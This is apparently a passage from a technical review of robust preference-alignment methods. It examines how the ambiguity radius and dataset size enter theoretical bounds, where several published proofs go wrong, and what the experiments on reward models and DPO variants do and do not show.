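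None of the five contributions listed in the paper is a bound on the number of comparisons. The learned reward model and the radius are inputs to its formulas. One version of the algorithm adjusts the radius according to how far the policy has moved from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable on responses unlike its training data. More comparisons of the original training responses would do little to reduce the reward model's error on these unfamiliar ones.

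### Preference probabilities under online training

When the policy generates the responses that raters compare, a systematic error in the labels can feed on itself. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, study this case. They start from SAIL, an online version of DPO that accounts for the effect of the policy on its own training pairs, and allow the true preference probability for every pair to differ from the raters' by up to ρ. The worst case always lies at one end of this interval, so the robust objective is exactly

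$$L_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}\,|s|,$$

where the average is over pairs that the current policy generates. The penalty has the same form as in DPO-PRO, but its strength does not depend on how divided the raters are.

The three label sets treat the same evidence differently. For a fixed pair, ρ = 0.1 and a policy free to fit the data, the predicted shares are:

| Observed share | DPO-PRO | Robust ranking, K = 2 | Oracle-robust |
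|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 83% | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | Excluded |

The oracle-robust theorem does not cover near-unanimous pairs because every probability must stay between 0 and 1 after any permitted change. With ρ = 0.1, all observed shares must lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

Because θ also determines which pairs the policy generates, the objective is no longer convex, even for log-linear policies. Li and colleagues show that it is weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖². They prove that training reaches an approximately stationary point using $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ labelled pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε bounds the squared length of the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective. If ε bounds the length itself, the count becomes $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$. A small gradient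 means that the parameters are close to a point where the original objective is nearly flat, but that point need not be near the best policy.

Wu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for rankings of responses that the policy generates, with a constant that grows as $K^6$, so ranking four responses instead of two multiplies that factor by 64. Both theorems keep ρ fixed, so further labels bring training closer to a stationary point of the robust objective but don't provide an estimate of how wrong the raters are.

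### Preferences without a reward

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that preferences come from rewards. It uses a finite list of responses and a table of the probability that each response beats each other one, and these preferences may contain cycles. The policy plays against an opponent that chooses a competing policy and also picks the probability table from an ambiguity set. The set limits the sum of the KL divergences over all pairs to a radius ρ, so the opponent can concentrate all of the allowed divergence on the few comparisons that matter most.

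They suggest two sources for the radius ρ. If the table is estimated from a finite dataset, concentration inequalities can supply a radius that shrinks as the data grow. If ρ represents differences between groups of users, it stays the same as the data grow.

In the earlier cycle among A, B and C, each response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time, while a policy that chooses among the three at random wins half the time against any opponent. With 100 votes on each pair, a large-sample 95 per cent radius is about 0.039, and the random policy's guaranteed win rate falls to about 44 per cent. With 10,000 votes per pair, the guaranteed rate is above 49 per cent. These figures omit the KL penalties that the full method applies to both players.

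Finding the opponent's best choice exactly is hard in general because it requires minimising a concave function over a convex set. The algorithm therefore replaces the fixed radius with a penalty α per unit of divergence and updates the policy, the competitor, the table and the penalty together. The resulting value never exceeds the true robust value, apart from a small adjustable error from keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1. Under the paper's conditions, the shortfall is at most $\rho\,\alpha_{\min}$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest allowed penalty.

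The same conditions require $\alpha_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The guaranteed shortfall therefore cannot fall below $\rho/(4\tau)$ unless a further exactness condition holds. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.5, which is too large to be useful for a win rate. Raising τ to 1 lowers the limit to 0.05 but keeps the policy much closer to the reference.

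*Robust Nash Alignment* also proves that the algorithm's average error falls as $1/\sqrt T$. T is the number of iterations run on a probability table that the developer has already estimated, and the rate does not depend on how many votes were used to estimate that table. In tests on summarisation, external language model judges preferred the method to its non-robust counterpart in five of six configurations. The paper presents these experiments as illustrations of the method and says they do not verify any guarantee.

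## How do the radius and the dataset size work together, in theory and in experiments?

To train a robust model, a developer must choose a radius and collect n comparisons. The theorems show how n must grow for a more accurate result, but the role of the radius is very different from one theorem to another. The experiments vary the radius but provide almost no evidence about the effect of n.

### The radius in each bound

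The two minibatch results below are by Mandal and colleagues, the Wasserstein and KL results for DPO by Xu and colleagues, and the REBEL results by Sahu and Wells.

| Guarantee | Where ρ enters | Required n as ρ falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch DPO, TV | Factor $(1+2\rho)^2$ | Falls slightly |
| Minibatch RLHF value, TV | Factor $\rho^4/\nu^2$, where ν is the smallest prompt probability | Falls to zero as printed |
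| Wasserstein DPO | Only through the coverage constant λ | Falls to its value at nominal coverage |
| KL DPO | Range of the dual variable α, and λ | Grows without limit |
| Wasserstein REBEL | Logarithm of the largest α, and λ | Can grow slowly |
| KL REBEL | Range of α, and λ | Grows without limit |

The Wasserstein DPO bound contains no ρ, but a larger ambiguity set lowers λ, from its nominal value $\lambda_0$ to as little as $(\sqrt{\lambda_0}-\rho)^2$ if comparisons can move freely in feature space. With $\lambda_0=0.01$ and the other settings that gave 2.7 billion comparisons earlier, the bound first beats the trivial one at these sizes:

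| Radius ρ | Coverage constant λ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 2.7 billion |
| 0.02 | 0.0064 | 6.5 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 43 billion |
| 0.08 | 0.0004 | 1.7 trillion |

The robust minimiser $\theta_\rho$ also changes with the radius. If two developers use the same n and λ but different radii, they get the same bound on the distance from their estimate to the robust minimiser, but each has a different minimiser.

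In the KL theorem, Xu and colleagues call the limits on α universal constants, but both depend on ρ. If the losses span a range R, the worst distribution at a given α has a KL divergence of at most $R^2/(8\alpha^2)$ from the nominal one. At the best α this divergence equals ρ, so

$$\alpha\;\le\;\frac{R}{\sqrt{8\rho}} .$$

For small radii, the best α is roughly the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. A smaller radius therefore raises both limits on α, $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$. This increases the $\alpha_{\max}^2$ in the required n and decreases the exponential in $1/\alpha_{\min}$.

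Suppose that R = 0.4, as in the running example after subtracting the smallest loss, and that the standard deviation of the losses is never below 0.06. (It is zero at the reference policy, which the theorem has to exclude anyway.) With the exponent corrected, the part of n that depends on α is:

| Radius ρ | Range of α | Factor in the proof | Factor with a tighter range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 460 | 40 |
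| 0.02 | 0.3 to 1 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 0.002 | 0.9 to 3.2 | 23 | 0.25 |
| 0.0002 | 3 to 10 | 130 | 0.18 |

The required dataset size rises at small radii because the proof uses a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, but the proof replaces this range with the maximum value, $e^{R/\alpha}$. The minimum value is 1, so the true range is $e^{R/\alpha}-1$. For large α, this is about $R/\alpha$, which cancels the α in front. The last column uses the true range, and the required dataset size then falls steadily as the radius shrinks, as it should when the problem approaches ordinary DPO.

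Robust reinforcement learning has had the same difficulty. Some of its sample-size bounds contain $1/\rho^2$, so making the radius ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred, even though the robust problem is then closer to the ordinary one. For total variation, the sharper analysis by Shi and colleagues avoids this growth.

### The factor in the minibatch theorem

The derivation of the factor $(1+2\rho)^2$ for total variation (TV) contains an error, so it does not support the small increase in sample size that the factor implies. The factor is 1.96 at a radius of 0.2 and only 9 at a radius of 1, where the ball contains every reweighting of the data. Mandal and colleagues use a lemma to bound how far a minibatch's estimate of the worst-case loss falls below the true value on average. For this they need to limit the root mean square of the density ratio, and they bound it by the mean,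 which they in turn bound by $1+2\rho$. But the root mean square is never smaller than the mean, so bounding the mean does not limit it. A TV ball allows the probability of a rare comparison to be multiplied by any amount, which leaves the root mean square with no upper limit.

The rare-loss example contradicts the resulting lemma. With losses between 0 and 1, ρ = 0.2 and minibatches of 10,000, the lemma implies that the average estimate is at most 0.15 below the true worst case. But if a loss of 1 occurs once in 100 million comparisons and all other losses are 0, the true worst case is 0.2 and the average estimate is almost zero.

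The proof can be repaired by assuming that every possible comparison has a nominal probability of at least ν. The mean squared density ratio is then at most $1+4\rho^2/\nu$, and this bound would replace $(1+2\rho)^2$. For ν = 1/100,000 and ρ = 0.2, the factor rises from 1.96 to about 16,000.

Mandal and colleagues use this corrected inequality in their theorem on policy value. Their proof gives a factor of $(1+4\rho^2/\nu)^2$, which the theorem abbreviates to $\rho^4/\nu^2$. The full factor is 1 at a radius of zero, so data is still needed there, even though the abbreviated factor vanishes. A more serious problem is the condition that every prompt in a minibatch of size n must keep a worst-case weight of at least $q_{\min}$, because the required n grows at least as fast as $1/q_{\min}^2$. Since the weights add up to one, $q_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1/n, so n would have to be at least a multiple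 of $n^2/\varepsilon^4$. For small ε no minibatch size satisfies this. The TV worst case also normally removes a prompt's entire weight once ρ reaches 1/n, so a fixed radius rules out large minibatches.

### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

A developer can use the radius to guard against an unlucky sample. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is usually the mean plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation. Setting $\rho = 2.7/n$ makes the added term 1.64 standard errors, the usual margin for a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound on the average loss. With 100,000 comparisons, the radius is 0.000027 and the added term is 0.5 per cent of the standard deviation. The added term shrinks as $n$ grows, so robust training approaches ordinary training.

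A radius that guards against a real difference between raters and users cannot shrink in this way. At ρ = 0.2, the chi-squared term is 45 per cent of the standard deviation at any n. In the invented example of the thorough and brief responses, a TV radius of 0.2 keeps the prediction 20 percentage points below the raters' true share no matter how many raters vote, while the standard error falls from 3.8 points with 100 votes to 0.1 points with 100,000.

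The two purposes require very different radii. In the invented case, a TV radius of 0.06 covers the sampling error with 100 votes, but covering the users takes a radius of 0.60. A developer who sets the radius from n gets almost no protection against the shift to those users, and even less with each additional vote.

The theorems for robust DPO can also be applied with a radius that shrinks as n grows. For Wasserstein balls with $\rho=1/\sqrt n$ and $\lambda_0=0.01$, the coverage argument fails at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the radius raises the sample size required by the bound by only about 50 per cent. This increase vanishes as n grows further because the shrinking ball protects against less and less distribution shift.

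### What the training code minimises

The theorems by Xu and colleagues concern the exact minimiser of the empirical robust loss. Finding it is impractical for a language model, so their code minimises a simpler surrogate objective. For the Wasserstein ball of order 2 the surrogate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}\,.$$

The penalty comes from a first-order approximation. In the worst case, every comparison can move a little, as long as the root-mean-square move is at most ρ. A small move changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the move. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average loss then rises by at most about ρ times the root-mean-square gradient, and moves proportional to the gradients reach this bound.

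The approximation omits a part of order $\rho^2$. Xu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for radii of order $1/\sqrt n$, which are meant to guard against an unlucky sample. At such radii the omitted part is of order $1/n$ and therefore smaller than the sampling error. At a fixed radius, the omitted part does not shrink as $n$ grows. If the surrogate differs from the exact robust loss by at most Δ at every θ, minimising the surrogate adds up to 2Δ to the excess robust loss, and more data does not reduce this term.

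The gradient also requires a numerical representation of the text, and the radius is measured in the units of that representation. The surrogate protects against direct changes in the labels only if the label is a coordinate of $z$. If the label is included as a number between 0 and 1, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to it is minus the reward gap, so the surrogate penalises confident predictions much as DPO-PRO does. If $z$ includes only the text, the penalty makes predictions less sensitive to wording.

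For the KL ball, the surrogate weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where the fixed temperature τ replaces the dual variable α. (The published formula subtracts the average loss in the exponent, but this cancels when the weights are normalised.) With τ fixed, the radius changes during training because it is roughly the variance of the losses divided by $2\tau^2$. At τ = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.06 gives a radius of 0.18, and a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a radius of 0.045. At the start of training every DPO loss equals log 2, so the radius is zero.

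If each gradient step treats the weights as constants, this method minimises

$$\tau\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

the fixed-temperature loss that Kim and colleagues attribute to Dr. DPO. For log-linear policies its minimiser is the exact robust solution for some radius, but the developer learns which one only after training. The KL theorem, which fixes the radius in advance, does not cover it.

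The surrogate is still easier to analyse than the problem it replaces. The logarithm does not change where the minimum lies, so training minimises an ordinary average of the independent terms $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, and the gradient argument for ordinary DPO applies. For a minimiser inside the norm limit and a dataset with coverage λ, the distance to the population minimiser at the same τ falls as $n^{-1/2}$, with no condition on coverage after a shift. The constant, however, is still exponential in $1/\tau$. With losses spanning 0.4, the required n contains a factor of $e^{0.8/\tau}$, which is about 3,000 at τ = 0.1 and more than $10^{34}$ at τ = 0.01.

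Sahu and Wells use the same two surrogates for REBEL, so their fast-rate theorems for exact robust minimisers do not cover the policies they train either. For chi-squared balls, they solve for the dual variable directly but use the incorrect formula from their Proposition 6.2. Mandal and colleagues compute the worst-case weights for each minibatch with a convex solver, so their DPO algorithm matches their theorem, apart from the neural network and the error in the bias lemma. For reinforcement learning, they analyse one training algorithm, natural policy gradient, but train with a more common one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

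### Radii from 0 to 1 on one dataset

Mandal and colleagues tried the widest range of radii in their experiments. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on 400,000 comparisons from the public Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two responses first, and averaged the results over five training runs. They tested the DPO policies on held-out Unified-Feedback data, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

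| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best robust reward model beats the ordinary one by 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance given standard errors of 0.5 and 0.4. In a related experiment that left one source out of the training data, two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 73.0, so retraining the baseline can change the average by the same amount. Some of the scores that make up the average also move in opposite directions. At ρ = 0.2, the reasoning score rises from 66.8 to 71.4, while the score on difficult chat examples falls from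 45.0 to 42.5. With Mistral-7B, a larger model, the ordinary reward model scored 79.3 and no robust one did better.

The collapse at larger radii is much clearer, but it varies between runs. A separate table for the same model and dataset gives 74.6 at ρ = 0.4 and 73.4 at ρ = 1, and Mandal and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If these results are from runs included in the five-run averages, the other four runs averaged about 58 at ρ = 0.4 and 40 at ρ = 1.

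The theory predicts a low score at ρ = 1, because the ball then contains a distribution that puts all the probability on the single hardest comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model either label can occur for any pair, so every reward model has a loss of at least log 2 on some possible comparison. A model that gives all responses the same reward has a loss of exactly log 2 on every comparison, so it minimises the robust loss, but it would score only about 50. The theorem's small factor of 9 does not contradict this, because the theorem guarantees a low robust loss, not high accuracy.

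Minibatch size also matters, because the worst case over a TV ball moves a share ρ of the weight onto the hardest comparison in the minibatch. The reward-model runs used minibatches of 16 per device. If the solver worked on each of these separately, the hardest comparison received 26 per cent of the weight at ρ = 0.2 and 46 per cent at ρ = 0.4. The gradient was then about as noisy as an ordinary one from 9 comparisons at ρ = 0.2, or from 4 at ρ = 0.4. Larger minibatches would not help much at ρ = 0.4, because one comparison would still carry at least 40 per cent of the weight.

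Small minibatches also weaken the protection that a radius nominally gives. At ρ = 1 and a minibatch of 8, the size used for DPO, each step trains on the hardest of eight comparisons. Over many random minibatches, no comparison becomes more than 8 times as common as before, and the resulting distribution is a TV distance of 0.65 from the nominal one. With minibatches of 16, the distance is 0.78. So two developers who both set ρ = 1 but use different minibatch sizes are solving different problems.

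This may partly explain why robust DPO did not collapse. The exact solution at ρ = 1 is the reference policy, yet the trained policy scored 64.5 on Unified-Feedback, against 60.9 for ordinary DPO. That gain is hard to explain as protection against distribution shift, because the test comparisons come from the same collection as the training data. With unlimited data and complete training, ordinary DPO would have the lowest possible loss on those comparisons. The extra weight that robust DPO puts on hard comparisons may instead speed up learning in a single pass over the data, or improve rankings without lowering the loss.

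The reported standard errors understate the uncertainty in the gains on shifted data, because they reflect differences between training runs but not the small size of the test set. The individual HHH-Alignment scores are all consistent with a test set of 216 pairs, which alone gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. At that size, the gain from 69.2 to 70.6 amounts to three pairs, and the Mistral-7B gain from 75.5 to 80.6 at ρ = 0.4 amounts to 11.

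Mandal and colleagues used only 5,000 training examples for PPO. In a single run at ρ = 0.1, the RewardBench average rose from 48.7 to 52.3. About 3.0 of the 3.6 points came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The test counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the better response a higher probability. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so both policies gave the wrong solution a higher probability more often than not. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so a change in accuracy may partly reflect a change in how the policy treats length.

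### Shifted objectives and leaderboard scores

Xu and colleagues ran the emotion experiment, as did Sahu and Wells. It tests a shift in what the labels reward. They trained GPT-2 with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, then varied the weight on anger from 0 to 1 in the evaluation. One version added the two weighted scores. Another raised each score to the power of its weight and multiplied the results, so a text with no sign of one emotion scored zero whenever that emotion had any weight.

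The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. If they enter the Bradley-Terry model unscaled, the shift from training to a test on anger alone changes the preference share for any pair by at most 42 percentage points in the added version. A TV radius of 0.42 would therefore cover the whole change in labels for a fixed set of pairs. However, neither surrogate takes a TV radius as input, so the experiment does not show whether a radius matched to the shift gives the protection that the theory guarantees.

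The Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO stayed steady in the original experiment. In the replication by Sahu and Wells, which used 64 held-out prompts, they improved only modestly on ordinary DPO. The robust versions of REBEL did better there, and the chi-squared version was the most stable. The printed chi-squared objective is wrong, so the chi-squared result depends on which objective the code minimised.

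In a larger test, both teams trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues combined two objectives with equal weight, trained for four epochs, and evaluated the models on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. They repeated this for three pairs of training objectives, and both robust methods beat DPO on every evaluation objective each time. Sahu and Wells used 128 test prompts and found further gains for robust REBEL on the unseen objectives.

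As with Unified-Feedback, the robust methods also scored higher on objectives that the models were trained on, in this case correctness and helpfulness, which formed one of the three pairs. The evaluation measures the reward of generated responses, so a method can score higher by straying less from the responses that the comparisons covered, which is useful but different from the protection that an ambiguity set describes.

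In their experiment with best-and-worst pairs from ten responses, Xu and colleagues scored the responses with ArmoRM and evaluated the trained models on six public benchmarks:

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mixed hard tasks (BBH) | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
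| 1B, KL, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KL, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KL, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Instruction following improved at every model size, while multistep reasoning got worse, most of all in the 8B model. Xu and colleagues trained the Wasserstein version only for the two smaller models, and it had a smaller effect. In the 3B model, it raised the instruction-following score to 0.62 and lowered the mathematics score to 0.06.

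The table does not include the models before preference training, so it cannot show whether the KL method added a skill or DPO removed one. After DPO, the 8B model solves 3 per cent of the mathematics problems, fewer than the 1B and 3B models, which suggests that DPO did damage. The KL method may have preserved an ability that the model already had.

The temperatures are also very low. At τ = 0.01, a comparison gets about 150 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, and at τ = 0.005 it gets about 22,000 times the weight. Unless the losses were almost equal, training at these temperatures depended mostly on a few of the hardest comparisons. The KL guarantee has its largest constants in this low-temperature range.

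### Choosing a radius without users' labels

None of these experiments uses knowledge of the population to be served to set the radius. Mandal and colleagues trained at six positive radii and identified the best ones on the test benchmarks, which requires labels from the populations the ambiguity set is meant to represent. This also favours the robust method, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to beat a single baseline score even if the radius has no effect. Xu and colleagues report one or two settings per method and model. At the 8B model size, the higher temperature is better for instruction following and the lower one for mathematics, so the choice depends on which test the developer cares about.

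For models trained on Unified-Feedback, the best radius on MT-Bench was 0.1 for the reward model and 0.4 for DPO. The distance between the two populations is the same in both cases, so the best radius does not behave like a measure of that distance. It seems to reflect how reweighting interacts with the loss, the minibatches and the length of training.

A developer can take a few starting points from theory. The number of comparisons gives a radius for sampling error, the size of the smallest group to be protected gives a cap on the density ratio, and coverage gives a radius above which the parameter bound fails. With labels from a small sample of users, the developer could estimate the distance directly. In the invented case, votes from 100 users would give an estimated preference share of 23 per cent, give or take 8 points. But the developer could also train on those labels, which makes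 an ambiguity set around the raters less necessary.

A developer can also remove one source from the training data, train at several radii on the rest and test on the removed source, treating it as the unknown population. Mandal and colleagues ran a similar test. They removed a source of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested on HHH-Alignment, which covers similar questions. The score rose from 78.2 to 80.6 at both ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8. They also removed conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and tested on MT-Bench. The ordinary reward model scored 73.1, and every model trained with a positive radius scored lower. A developer would therefore choose a radius of 0.2 or 0.8 based on the first test, but 0 based on the second.

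### No test of the predicted rates

None of the three papers describes an experiment in its main text that varies n with everything else fixed. Mandal and colleagues used 400,000 comparisons for the main DPO runs and 20,000 for another set, but evaluated the two on different benchmarks. The tasks of Sahu and Wells differ in scale, but also in the model and the reward. Even if only n varied, benchmark scores would be a poor test of the theorems, because they don't measure the excess robust loss or the distance to the robust minimiser.

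A direct test would need a synthetic problem with a log-linear policy, where the nominal distribution is known and $\theta_\rho$ can be computed. Increasing the number of comparisons from n to 16n at the same radius would cut the parameter error to a half if the slow rate holds and to a quarter if the fast rate holds. Repeating this at several radii would show whether n must grow as the coverage and dual-variable constants predict. The problem would have to include rare comparisons with high losses, because without them even a method with a slow worst-case guarantee can appear to converge at the fast rate.
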